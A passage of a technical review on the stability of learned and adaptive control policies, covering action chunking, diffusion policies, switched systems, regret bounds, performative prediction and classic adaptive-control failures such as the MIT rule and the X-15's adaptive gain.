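Delay normally makes a loop less stable, but it can help here because the learned policy responds badly to its own errors, and an older observation contains fewer of them. Lazzati and colleagues proved that when the environment does not amplify disturbances but may not damp them either, chunks of k steps and delays of k steps each reduce the worst-case error growth over H steps from order 2ᴴ to order (k+1)^(H/k). For H = 20 and k = 10, this is a reduction from about a million to 121.

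Compounding error is only part of their explanation. People pause, for example when gripping a drawer handle, and a policy given only the current state has no information about how long the pause has lasted. They also argue that a chunked policy acts like an ensemble, because it learns to predict the same action from several earlier observations. Random delays use all these predictions, and on a real arm, policies with random delays matched or beat chunking in three tasks, with 50 trials per method on each task. But at 50 to 60 actions per second, the delayed policies no longer matched chunking.

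#### Do errors fade during a chunk?

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether errors fade in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. He disturbed one action and compared the result with an undisturbed run, first with the remaining actions fixed and then with a policy that replanned at every step. He counted a state as stable if the deviation shrank by at least a factor of two over the measurement window, and as unstable if it grew by at least that much.

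With fixed actions and a window of 24 steps, at most 5.5% of states in any dataset were stable, and between 3% and 31% were unstable. The rest showed no clear change of that size. With a window of eight steps, 40% to 85% were unstable. Deviations typically grew in the first few steps and then levelled off. Incremental stability permits early growth, through the constant C, but requires the deviation to decay afterwards. These runs rarely showed this decay within 24 steps.

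Replanning often stopped the clear growth seen under fixed actions, but it almost never turned that growth into clear shrinkage. The measurements therefore give little support to the premise of Zhang and colleagues' guarantee in these tasks, though the levelling off differs from unchecked exponential growth. Goyal disturbed only one action per run, so the experiment does not show how repeated errors add up.

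### Diffusion policies

A diffusion policy produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it over several steps. Its randomness can differ from state to state, so it again does not meet the definition of a simple policy.

Randomizing the action could help by replacing certain growth of the deviation with rare but severe failures. For example, suppose the system is x(t+1) = ±1.1x(t) + u(t) and the learner does not know the sign. A policy that chooses u = 1.1x or u = −1.1x with equal probability has an even chance of removing the deviation at each step, and otherwise multiplies it by 2.2. After ten steps, only about one run in a thousand still has a deviation, but in that run it is about 2,700 times its original size.

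Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning on their hard construction, and that adding chunks reduced the drift further. They also proved that a broad class of smooth random policies still has either exponential error growth or an error that shrinks more slowly with data than the error on the expert's states.

Random actions do not seem to explain the success of these policies on standard robot tasks. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared flow policies, which are close relatives of diffusion policies, with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that demand high precision. On Tool Hang, they succeeded 78% of the time, against 58% for regression. When the demonstrations came from a deterministic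 policy, the gap narrowed, with success rates of 72% and 64%.

Replacing the flow policy's random action with its average action lowered success on Tool Hang only from 80% to 76%. A deterministic policy that predicts an action and refines it once performed about as well as the flow policies, as long as training added noise before the refinement. Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit to more plausible actions in unfamiliar states. All three kinds of policy had the same error on held-out data, so held-out error could not have identified the better ones.

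A common reason given for using diffusion policies is that experts handle the same situation in several different ways, which regression would average into a bad action. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found little such variety in standard simulated benchmarks, where regression remained competitive.

### Demonstrations that include recovery

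In the two-environment example, a single demonstration with x₁ away from zero would reveal the missing correction. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the expert's states are spread smoothly enough in every direction, the error of ordinary behaviour cloning in operation grows at most in proportion to H rather than exponentially, apart from a term for poorly covered states. This holds even if the environment is unstable without the expert. However, skilled experts tend to stay close to a narrow path, so their demonstrations may not meet this condition.

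Zhang and colleagues propose creating the spread deliberately. During some demonstrations, the robot adds random noise to the expert's action before carrying it out, but the recording keeps the expert's intended action. The expert then has to recover, so the data include examples of recovery. Because the noise enters through the actions, as the learned policy's own errors will, it pushes the state furthest in the directions where such errors grow most, and it does not need to reach every possible state.

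When half the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the policy's error in operation provably grows at most in proportion to the task's length, for smooth environments that the expert keeps stable. The clean half matters because noise can shift the average demonstrated path away from the one the policy will follow. On the simulated cheetah, training on the expert's intended actions improved performance at a noise level where training on the noisy actions badly degraded it.

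The same experiments compared this single round of data collection with two methods that collect data repeatedly. In DAgger (2011), the expert chooses actions for states that the learned policy reaches, while DART (2017) fits the noise to the learned policy's errors. Noise of a fixed size performed about as well as both on the cheetah, and more reliably on a simulated humanoid. It may be impractical for delicate work, where a random push could ruin the task.

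### Known dynamics, expert corrections and discrete actions

The lower bounds do not apply to a learner that knows the environment's equations. In environment 1, such a learner could restrict its search to values of k between −2.4 and −0.4, all of which keep the closed loop stable, although this search may be slow in larger problems. The bounds also do not apply to methods such as DAgger, in which the expert can correct the policy after seeing where it goes.

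The older bounds limit error growth for truly discrete actions, but not automatically for continuous actions rounded to a finite set. Cao and Xie show that if the environment is incrementally stable and the policy's action probabilities change gradually with the state, the extra cost is at most of order H/√n + H²q, where q is the average rounding error. More demonstrations shrink only the H/√n term.

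They also construct a case in which a learned rounding scheme has an arbitrarily small average error on the expert's data, but the rounded expert loses a constant amount of reward per step. The scheme rounds a few rare actions badly, and those errors take the policy into states where it keeps making them. Evenly spaced bins avoid this failure by limiting the error of every action. As another remedy, they propose running the policy in a learned model from the first observation and carrying out the resulting actions without observing again, which is the same as using a chunk as long as the whole task. This reduces the rounding term from H²q to Hq, but it requires an accurate model and a stable environment.

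## Environments that drift, switch or respond to the policy

A policy can be stable in every environment it meets and still fail because of how the environment changes. The environment may drift, as when a robot's joints wear down over months. It may switch abruptly, as when the robot picks up a load. Or it may respond to the policy, as when drivers jam a road because a navigation system recommended it. In the equations of the loop, drift and switching change p(t) regardless of what the policy does. When the environment responds to the policy, p depends on the policy, which creates a second feedback loop around the first.

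### Stable at every moment but not over time

With one state variable, switching between stable environments is harmless, because each step multiplies the deviation by a fixed factor smaller than 1 in size. With two variables it can be fatal. Suppose that the closed loop follows x(t+1) = A₁x(t) at some steps and x(t+1) = A₂x(t) at others, where

A₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]], A₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

Suppose the matrix A₁ takes the state (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0), and the matrix A₂ takes it to (0, 2x₁). All the eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, and either matrix acting alone sends every state to zero in two steps. But if the two alternate, starting with A₁, the state (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0). It doubles in size at every step, so after 20 steps it is more than a million times its original size.

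Eigenvalues describe what happens when the same matrix acts repeatedly. A₁ doubles a deviation in x₂ and moves it into x₁, where a second step of A₁ would erase it. If A₂ acts instead, it doubles the deviation again and moves it back to x₂. Checking the eigenvalues at each step would not reveal this growth.

### Slow drift, dwell time and common Lyapunov functions

The system becomes stable again if the environment changes slowly enough. Suppose the environment rotates by an angle θ at each step, so that each step's matrix is A₁ in the rotated axes. Each matrix still has only zero eigenvalues. In axes that rotate with the environment, the same matrix applies at every step, and its only nonzero eigenvalue has size 2·sin θ. Deviations therefore die out if the environment rotates by less than 30 degrees per step, and grow if it rotates by between 30 and 150 degrees. At 90 degrees, the system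 matches the alternating example except for some signs.

Switching is also safe if each environment lasts long enough. In the example, two steps are enough. *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a general theorem by Geromel and Colaneri that any finite set of stable matrices has a minimum dwell time T, such that the loop is stable if each matrix acts for at least T steps before the next switch. To find such a T, the analyst looks for an energy-like function Vᵢ(x) = xᵀPᵢx for each matrix Aᵢ. Vᵢ must fall at every step while Aᵢ acts, and after T steps of Aᵢ, the next matrix's function must be lower than Vᵢ was at the start of those steps.

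V₁ = x₁² + 5x₂² is a Lyapunov function for A₁, and V₂ = 5x₁² + x₂² is one for A₂. One step of A₁ takes (0, 1) to (2, 0) and lowers V₁ from 5 to 4. But V₂ is 20 at (2, 0), so switching to A₂ after one step raises the energy to four times its initial value. After two steps of A₁ without a switch, the state and both functions are zero.

Some switches can come early without causing instability if switches are rare enough on average. Suppose each step multiplies the energy by at most ρ < 1 and each switch multiplies it by at most m. After n steps and N switches, the energy is at most m^N·ρⁿ times its starting value. This bound shrinks if the average time between switches exceeds ln m/(−ln ρ). *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) discusses bounds of this kind, which depend heavily on the choice of energy functions. In the example, the required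 average time is 7.2 steps with the weight of 5 used above and 1.5 steps with a weight of 64.

If the environment may switch at any time, the loop is stable exactly when a single Lyapunov function decreases under every matrix, according to *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023). No such function exists for A₁ and A₂, because alternating them makes some states grow. If the 2s in these matrices were 0.9s, x₁² + x₂² would be such a function, because either matrix would multiply it by at most 0.81.

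In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) treat slow variation and average dwell time as standard conditions, including for loops in which an AI agent chooses the switches. These conditions all assume that the policy stabilises each environment separately. If it fails to stabilise one, as at a = 1.6 in the scalar example, the designer needs an upper limit on the time spent in that environment. Designers rarely control how long an environment lasts, so a dwell-time theorem is most useful when the policy does the switching or when physics limits how often the environment can change.

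### What regret bounds guarantee

In learning theory, a learner's regret is how much worse its total cost or reward is than the best it could have achieved. Static regret compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight, and dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each moment. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) uses dynamic regret because the best policy may change with the environment. If a is 1.2 in half of all trials and 1.6 in the rest, the compromise gain K = 1.06 from the domain-randomisation example has no static regret among fixed gains. However, its cost is higher than that of the best policy for each value of a, so its dynamic regret grows with every trial.

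No learner can keep up with an environment that changes arbitrarily, so the theorems limit the total change with a variation budget, V. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, adds up the changes in rewards and transition probabilities from one episode to the next. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) studies a learner that divides limited attention among several processes that keep changing on their own. Apart from logarithmic factors and the cost of estimating V, its dynamic regret over T episodes is at most of order

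T^(2/3)·V^(1/3).

The average regret per episode is then of order (V/T)^(1/3), which approaches zero if V grows more slowly than T. To halve it, the environment has to change eight times more slowly. If the environment changes at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to T and the bound no longer guarantees that average regret shrinks over time. The theorem also assumes that the learner has some chance of trying every action in every state during each episode, which for a robot would include states where it has fallen.

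A variation budget measures only the total amount of change, not its timing. A hundred small shifts in one direction use as much of the budget as a single jump of the same total size. But the speed of the change can determine stability, as the rotating environment shows.

#### Adversarial disturbances

In online non-stochastic control, an adversary chooses the disturbances and costs, and the learner controls a linear system without knowing either in advance. The usual benchmark is the best fixed linear policy, u = −Kx. *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (2025) argues that this benchmark is much less meaningful when the costs are not quadratic. For instance, if the cost is lowest at x = 1, a policy that pushes x towards 0 is easy to beat. *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* (2026) steers the system towards chosen resting states and relies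 on stable dynamics to make the actual state follow them.

*Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems using Online Convex Optimization* (2026) bounds dynamic regret by the sum of a constant, a multiple of the total variation in the costs, and a multiple of the total size of the disturbances. If the disturbances never fade, the last term grows in proportion to time, so the bound limits the average regret but does not show that it approaches zero. This is reasonable, since each new disturbance can push the system away from its best steady state.

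*Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives a dynamic regret bound of order T^(3/4) for a legged robot when there is no unmodelled noise. The bound on average regret then falls as T^(−1/4), a tenfold reduction over 10,000 steps. The theorem assumes that the estimated systems are stable, so it does not guarantee that the robot will stay upright.

### Low regret and a bounded state

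Regret adds up costs over time, while stability concerns where the state goes. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) shows when one implies the other for linear policies. It calls regret linear if, over T steps, it stays below C₀ + C·T for all bounded disturbances. Learning theorists would consider this a weak guarantee, because the average regret need not shrink. But under mild conditions on the environment, it implies that the loop is asymptotically stable, as long as the cost at every step is at least a fixed multiple of the squared state. This is because disturbances in an unstable loop can accumulate until the total squared deviation exceeds any linear bound.

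The condition on the cost is essential, and discounting violates it. For example, if the system is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), the discount factor is 0.5, and effort is weighted ten times as heavily as deviation, the policy with the lowest discounted cost is u = −0.144x. Without disturbances its regret is zero, because no policy does better. But under this policy the deviation grows by a factor of 1.056 at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 230 times its original size. Karapetyan and colleagues give a general version of this example. Reinforcement learning usually uses discount factors much closer to 1.

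A stable loop can also have high regret. In the same environment, the policy u = −0.21x multiplies deviations by 0.99 at each step, so the state always returns to zero, but slowly. If the cost function weights state and control equally, without discounting, the total cost is about 27 times the minimum.

A policy with sublinear regret can still fail badly at a single step. A regret of 100 over 10,000 steps averages only 0.01 per step, but if the cost is x², it allows one deviation of 10 with no deviation at the other 9,999 steps. The regret bound therefore does not guarantee safety for a robot that falls over at a deviation of 5.

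### When the environment responds to the policy

Regret usually compares policies in the environments that the learner encountered. This is fair when outside causes, such as the weather, change the environment, but not when the learner's own choices do, because a different policy would then have encountered different environments.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of this problem for predictive models in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that judges an applicant to be risky may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

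Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The usual response to changed data is to retrain:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ(t)).

Three numbers decide whether this is guaranteed to settle. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves when θ changes by one unit. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with θ or with the data, and the strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss in θ. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single point from any start if

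ε < γ/β.

Changing the deployed model by a distance d moves the data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Since the slope rises at a rate of at least γ, the next model moves by at most (εβ/γ)·d, so retraining is a contraction when εβ/γ < 1.

Retraining may not converge if any of the conditions fails. For example, suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ for the deployed θ. The loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. Retraining from any nonzero θ then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε > 0 is.

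### Stable and optimal predictions

In the simplest example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a biased coin. A feature X is 1 or −1 with equal probability here, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, so it depends partly on the prediction. Under squared loss, the best model for the latest data matches the true probability, and retraining follows

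θ(t+1) = μ + ε·θ(t).

In this scalar loop, each round multiplies the deviation from the fixed point by ε, so the loop converges if ε is between −1 and 1. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, starting from zero, θ goes through 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248 towards the fixed point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable because retraining there returns the same model. This differs from stability in control theory. If the outcome isn't limited to probabilities, ε could be 1.5. The point μ/(1 − ε) = −2μ would still be performatively stable, but retraining from any other starting point would move θ away from it.

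The performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model may do better on the data *that* model produces. The average squared error of a deployed θ is

¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | True chance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
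| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, which makes them less accurate as probabilities but also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A lender's model could lower its error in the same way, by overstating risks and so causing more of the borrowers it rates as risky to default. Optimal here means only that the model has the lowest error, and the people affected may well prefer the stable model.

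Perdomo and colleagues also proved that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The choice between a stable point and an optimum therefore matters less when feedback is weak (small ε). They tested retraining on a credit-scoring simulator that combined real financial records with an assumed rule for how applicants respond.

### Strong and sudden responses

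Many real responses are strong. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers outcomes of the form s + b·h, where h is the model's current prediction and s is a signal that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. If b is above 1, ordinary retraining runs away. Adding a penalty of strength δ on large predictions changes the update to

h(t+1) = (s + b·h(t))/(1 + δ),

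which converges if b is smaller than 1 + δ in size. With b = 3 and δ = 6, the predictions settle at s/4. They are far too small as forecasts, but they rank the videos correctly.

Hardt concludes that if clicks are 90% due to display ranking and 10% due to quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. This conclusion depends on the feedback being equally strong for every item. Suppose two videos have signals of 1 and 1.5 but feedback strengths of 0.8 and 0.2. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 5 and about 1.9, so the worse video ranks higher. A penalty of δ = 6 changes the predictions to 0.16 and 0.22, which restores the right order. Hardt's equations allow for unequal feedback, and he notes that the result then need not be proportional to the signal.

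The designer can also use retraining to measure how strong the feedback is. In the coin example, θ rises by 0.2 and then by 0.04, and the ratio of the second step to the first is ε. The designer can then compute both the stable and the optimal point without further retraining. But if the environment is also drifting for other reasons, the ratio reflects both effects. If the drift is periodic and the feedback is weak enough, retraining converges to a repeating cycle of models rather than a single model.

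Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text from earlier versions. If half of each new training set comes from the latest model and half from real text, the model's difference from the real distribution halves every round. If developers keep all past data and half of each round's additions are real, the difference shrinks only as 1/√t after t rounds. These results assume unlimited data in every round, so they leave out sampling errors, which can cause models repeatedly trained on generated text to lose rare content.

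#### Responses with a threshold

Sudden responses are harder to analyze because no finite ε describes them. They arise whenever people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, which intervene when a student's predicted probability of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

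Suppose the outcome is 1 if the deployed θ is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. No single model is performatively stable, and retraining on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Starting from 0, retraining on all the data so far instead produces 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching ½.

Farina and Perdomo proved a general version for any learning algorithm whose static regret grows more slowly than time. If the deployed policy is a random choice among the models the algorithm has produced, no single model beats this mixture by more than the average regret on the data the mixture generates. The theorem needs no assumption about how people respond. The choice of algorithm still matters. In the threshold example, an equal mixture of 0.49 and 0.51 is within about 0.01 of being stable, while one of 0 and 1 is always wrong.

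Without randomisation, finding a single stable model can be intractable. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that the problem is PPAD-hard when ε is sufficiently far above γ/β, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for PPAD-hard problems.

### Performative control

When a policy changes its environment, we can ask both whether retraining converges and whether the loop is stable under each policy deployed along the way. Suppose drivers take more risks around a car that corrects more strongly, so that a = 1.2 + 0.9K under the policy u = −Kx. The designers measure a and choose the next K to cancel it exactly, so K(t+1) = 1.2 + 0.9K(t). This is the coin recursion with ε = 0.9, and it converges to K = 12.

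The deployed loop multiplies deviations by a − K. This factor is 1.2 with no policy, 1.08 under the first trained policy, and 0.97 under the second. The first policy is perfect for the environment the designers measured, but deploying it changes the environment, and the loop is unstable there. Retraining ends with a much stronger policy than stability requires, since K = 3 already gives a factor of 0.9.

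*Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) was the first paper to extend performative prediction to linear control. In its model, the policy affects the random variation in the environment's matrix at each step, but not the matrix's average. The environment's response early in a run influences every later state, so the paper weights the environment's sensitivity to the policy at each step by its effect on the rest of the run. Retraining converges to a unique stable policy if the sum of these weighted sensitivities is small enough.

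A small sum of sensitivities is enough if the loop is strongly stable. If the loop is unstable, the condition requires the early sensitivities to be exponentially smaller than the late ones. With growth of 10% per step over 60 steps, the limit on the first step's sensitivity is about 1/190 of the limit ten steps before the end.

Cai and colleagues simulated an investor who trades ten stocks over 60 days and whose strategy affects prices. Retraining converged under stable dynamics regardless of the order of the sensitivities, but under unstable dynamics it diverged when the sensitivities were in descending or random order. Cai and colleagues attribute the divergence to the absence of a stable policy, but their condition for such a policy to exist is sufficient, not necessary, so one may exist even when the condition fails.

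#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, even mixtures of policies are not always enough. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two ways of comparing a deployed policy with an alternative. Local stability weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it, while global stability weights it by how often the alternative would. Mandal's algorithm reaches local stability however the environment responds, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√T.

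Global stability is not always achievable. Mandal constructs a chain of states leading to a permanent reward or a permanent failure. In this chain, a mixture can be perfectly stable locally, but no mixture comes within a fixed distance of global stability. Like held-out error in imitation learning, the local measure gives little weight to states that the deployed policy rarely reaches.

If a policy can change the transition probabilities by at most η, a second algorithm gets within order γη/(1 − γ)³ of global stability, where γ is now the discount factor. Mandal also proves that no algorithm that sees only sampled trajectories can guarantee a gap smaller than order γη/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the two bounds differ by a factor of about 10,000, so it remains unclear how much feedback is tolerable in practice.

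A stable policy may also be far from optimal. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this to retraining methods that treat the latest environment as fixed, and proposes a method that accounts for how the environment responds to the policy. Mandal notes that guaranteeing an optimal policy, rather than just a stable one, requires extra regularity conditions.

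### Machines that retrain on their own data

The same problem arises with physical machines, even when no people respond to the policy, because the policy determines which states appear in its next training data. *High-Precision and High-Efficiency Trajectory Tracking for Excavators Based on Closed-Loop Dynamics* (2025) describes three rounds of training on a real excavator. The machine's ordinary feedback controller collected the data for the first round, the resulting policy collected the data for the second, and the second policy collected the data for the third, which trained only on the new recordings. The learned model covered both the excavator and its built-in controller. A policy trained on a model without the built-in controller tracked well in simulation but struggled on the real machine.

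Two different environments can produce identical recordings, as in the imitation example. Under the policy u = −0.5x, the environments x(t+1) = 1.2x + u and x(t+1) = 1.7x + 2u both produce x(t+1) = 0.7x. Under a new policy, u = −1.5x, the first multiplies deviations by −0.3 and the second by −1.3. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes a related bias that arises when a controller reacts to disturbances while collecting data. Its actions then correlate with the disturbances, and a network trained on the data can model the effects of the disturbances as part of the environment's own dynamics.

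Deploying the policy then moves the system again. In one dimension, Lippi's analysis implies that if the loop multiplies deviations by φ at each step, a small constant error e in the action shifts the resting point by about e/(1 − φ). At φ = 0.9, the shift is ten times the error. Near a resting point where the cost is lowest, the extra cost grows with the square of the shift, so it is about a hundred times what a shift of e would add. Lippi's remedy is to keep a conventional stabilising controller in the loop and let the network adapt slowly.

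Repeated retraining can also remove the shift. *Offline accuracy is not enough* (2026) applies it to a network that estimates a flow from wall sensors so that a controller can oppose the flow's motion. With its output spectrum corrected, the first version of the network stayed stable for a thousand cycles, but the flow settled into a pattern with larger fluctuations than in the training data. Retraining the network once or twice on the flow it had shaped reduced the fluctuations to roughly their level in the original training data. The procedure stops when the control actions barely change between rounds, a practical test for a fixed point of retraining.

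## Policies that keep adapting while they act

An adaptive policy changes during a run in response to what it observes, whereas retraining changes a policy between runs. Adapting during the run can avoid the compromise a fixed policy must make when the environment changes. In the domain-randomisation example, a single gain had to cover both a = 1.2 and a = 1.6 and was not the best for either. A policy that estimated a from its first few observations could then use the best gain for that value, and would perform worse than that gain only during those first steps.

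Adaptation adds a second feedback loop. Observations change the policy's parameters, the new parameters change its actions, and the actions change later observations. A policy that is stable at every fixed setting of its parameters can therefore be unstable while it adjusts them. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) argues that engineers had good reason to distrust adaptive control because several of its methods had flaws that were not immediately apparent.

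### The MIT rule

One of the earliest adaptive methods came from work on aircraft autopilots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1950s. The designer writes down a reference model, which responds to commands as the aircraft should. The policy adjusts a parameter to reduce the difference between the aircraft's output and the model's.

Suppose that the environment and the reference model follow

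environment: y'' + a·y' + b·y = kp·u

model: ym'' + a·ym' + b·ym = km·r

Here r is the pilot's command, a and b are known positive numbers, and kp, the strength of the environment's response, is positive but unknown. The policy is u = k·r, so the two outputs match when k = km/kp.

Let e = y − ym be the error. The MIT rule moves k in the direction that reduces e²:

k' = −(constant)·e·∂e/∂k.

If k changes slowly, ∂e/∂k is the environment's response to r, which is proportional to ym. The rule can use ym instead and absorb the unknown scale into an adaptation rate g:

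k' = −g·e·b·ym.

The factor b is there only to simplify the algebra. If the command stays at R, b·ym settles at km·R, and the rule becomes k' = −g·km·R·e. Subtracting the model's equation from the environment's gives

e'' + a·e' + b·e = (kp·k − km)·R.

Differentiating this and substituting for k' gives

e''' + a·e'' + b·e' + g·km·kp·R²·e = 0.

This is the governor's cubic again. By the Routh-Hurwitz test, the system is unstable when

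g·km·kp·R² > a·b.

With k fixed, this policy has no feedback, and the environment is stable on its own. Adaptation creates the only feedback loop, and that loop causes the instability.

Anderson describes the rule's failures as unpredictable, and the factor R² is one reason. With a = 2, b = 3 and the other constants equal to 1, a command of 2 makes the left side 4, and each swing of the error is about half as large as the last. A command of 3 makes the left side 9, and each swing is about 1.8 times as large as the last. An engineer who tested the autopilot only with small commands would see it adapt smoothly and miss the instability.

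### Bursting

An adaptive policy can also fail after running well for a long time. Suppose that the environment is x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), with true values a = 1.2 and b = 1, and the policy has to hold x at 1. It keeps estimates â and b̂ of the two unknowns and chooses the action that would bring x to 1 if they were right:

u = (1 − â·x)/b̂.

Once x has settled at 1, the action stays at −0.2. Every observation then gives the same equation, a − 0.2b = 1, which is not enough to determine both a and b. Any estimates with â = 1 + 0.2b̂ predict these observations perfectly.

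Sensor noise and small disturbances keep nudging the estimates. A nudge away from this line produces a prediction error, which the policy corrects, but a nudge along the line produces almost none. The estimates can therefore wander along it while x stays at its target. For estimates on the line, each step multiplies a deviation from the target by 1 − 1/b̂:

| b̂ | â | Factor per step |
|---|---|---|
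| 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | −1 |
| 0.45 | 1.09 | −1.22 |

When b̂ falls below 0.5, the loop becomes unstable. At b̂ = 0.45, a deviation of 0.001 alternates in sign and grows past 0.1 after 23 steps. Because x and u are no longer constant, the observations give a second equation, a − 2.42b = −1.22. The two equations have only one solution, a = 1.2 and b = 1. The policy recovers the right estimates, the oscillation dies out, and the wandering can start again. Engineers call these brief oscillations "bursting".

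To prevent bursting, the policy needs observations that keep pinning down every unknown. Let φ(t) be the vector of signals that the unknown parameters multiply, here (x(t), u(t)). The input is persistently exciting if there are a number of steps N and a constant α > 0 such that, for every starting time t and every vector v of length 1,

(v·φ(t))² + (v·φ(t+1))² + … + (v·φ(t+N−1))² ≥ α.

The condition requires φ to vary in every direction within every window of N steps. At rest, φ is always (1, −0.2), so the condition fails because the sum is zero for any v at right angles to φ. If the target alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 instead, the condition holds with N = 2 and α ≈ 0.075, but x keeps swinging by 10%.

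A designer can instead stop the adaptation while the observations are uninformative, or confine the estimates to a range known to be safe. Stopping the adaptation can leave the policy with outdated parameters if the environment changes in the meantime. Confining the estimates requires the designer to know the safe range in advance.

### Rohrs' counterexample

By about 1980, theorists had proved that certain adaptive policies would reduce the error to zero from any starting parameters. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the form of the environment's equations and lacked only their coefficients. Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT objected that no real environment satisfies this assumption, because motors, sensors and flexible structures always add fast dynamics that the equations leave out.

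Their example was an environment that the designer believes to be y' = −y + 2u. In reality, the action also passes through a fast second-order lag. The policy is u = θ·r − K·y, and it adapts both parameters:

θ' = −γ·e·r, K' = γ·e·y,

where γ is the adaptation rate. In the designer's version, the loop is stable for every positive K. With the lag included, its characteristic polynomial is

λ³ + 31λ² + 259λ + 229 + 458K,

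and the loop is stable only if 31 × 259 > 229 + 458K, which means that K must stay below about 17.

A small, steady vibration in the sensor reading is enough to push K past this limit. Suppose the command is a constant R and θ has adjusted so that the average error is zero. The reading is then R + n, where n is the vibration, and the error is n. The average of e·y is the average of n², which is always positive, so K keeps rising. θ rises with it and keeps the average output on target, which hides the problem until K approaches 17 and the loop begins to oscillate.

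According to Anderson, the counterexample was an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, but it does not disqualify them all. Ignoring the lag can ruin a fixed policy too, since a designer who trusted the first-order equation might choose K = 20. As in bursting, the constant command left K and θ unidentified. A command that varied enough at low frequencies, where the simple equation is accurate, would tend to pull K back towards a sensible value. Designers can also make the parameters leak slowly back towards a default, or have the algorithm ignore errors smaller than the expected noise. But the need for these remedies supports the counterexample's main point, that the original proofs did not cover realistic environments.

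If the command oscillates at a frequency where the real environment lags the reference model by more than a quarter of a cycle, the MIT rule on average moves k in the wrong direction, and slowing adaptation by reducing g does not correct this.

Anderson also warns that a model identified under one policy may be valid only for a limited range of policies. In Rohrs' example, a first-order model is usable when K is small. At K = 20, it predicts that deviations vanish almost at once, but the real loop oscillates with growing amplitude. An adaptive policy that relies on its current model can therefore make a change that destabilises the loop. Anderson raises related concerns about multiple-model adaptive control, which selects from a set of candidate models.

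### The X-15's adaptive gain

The best-known accident involving adaptive control happened to the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber released at 45,000 feet. Its highest flight reached 354,200 feet, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to work and small thrusters had to steer the aircraft. On the way down, the control surfaces went from having almost no effect to having a strong one within a minute or two. Two of the three aircraft used conventional stabilising systems, while the third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, which set its own gains.

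NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller that adjusted its own gain during flight. The controller compared the aircraft's turning rate with that of a reference model and moved the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. It raised the gain until the surfaces began a small, rapid oscillation, called a limit cycle, at the edge of instability, and lowered the gain if the oscillation exceeded a set size. The limit cycle indicated how strongly the aircraft was responding, so the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data.

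Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could corrupt the measurement and drive the gain too low. At high altitude the gain rose to its maximum, and it could stay there during re-entry because slack in the mechanical linkage hid the oscillation. During development, engineers also saw the gain drift past the stability limit when there was little motion, then cause brief shaking once the motion took up the slack. This resembles bursting, except that the hidden quantity was the stability limit rather than a pair of parameters.

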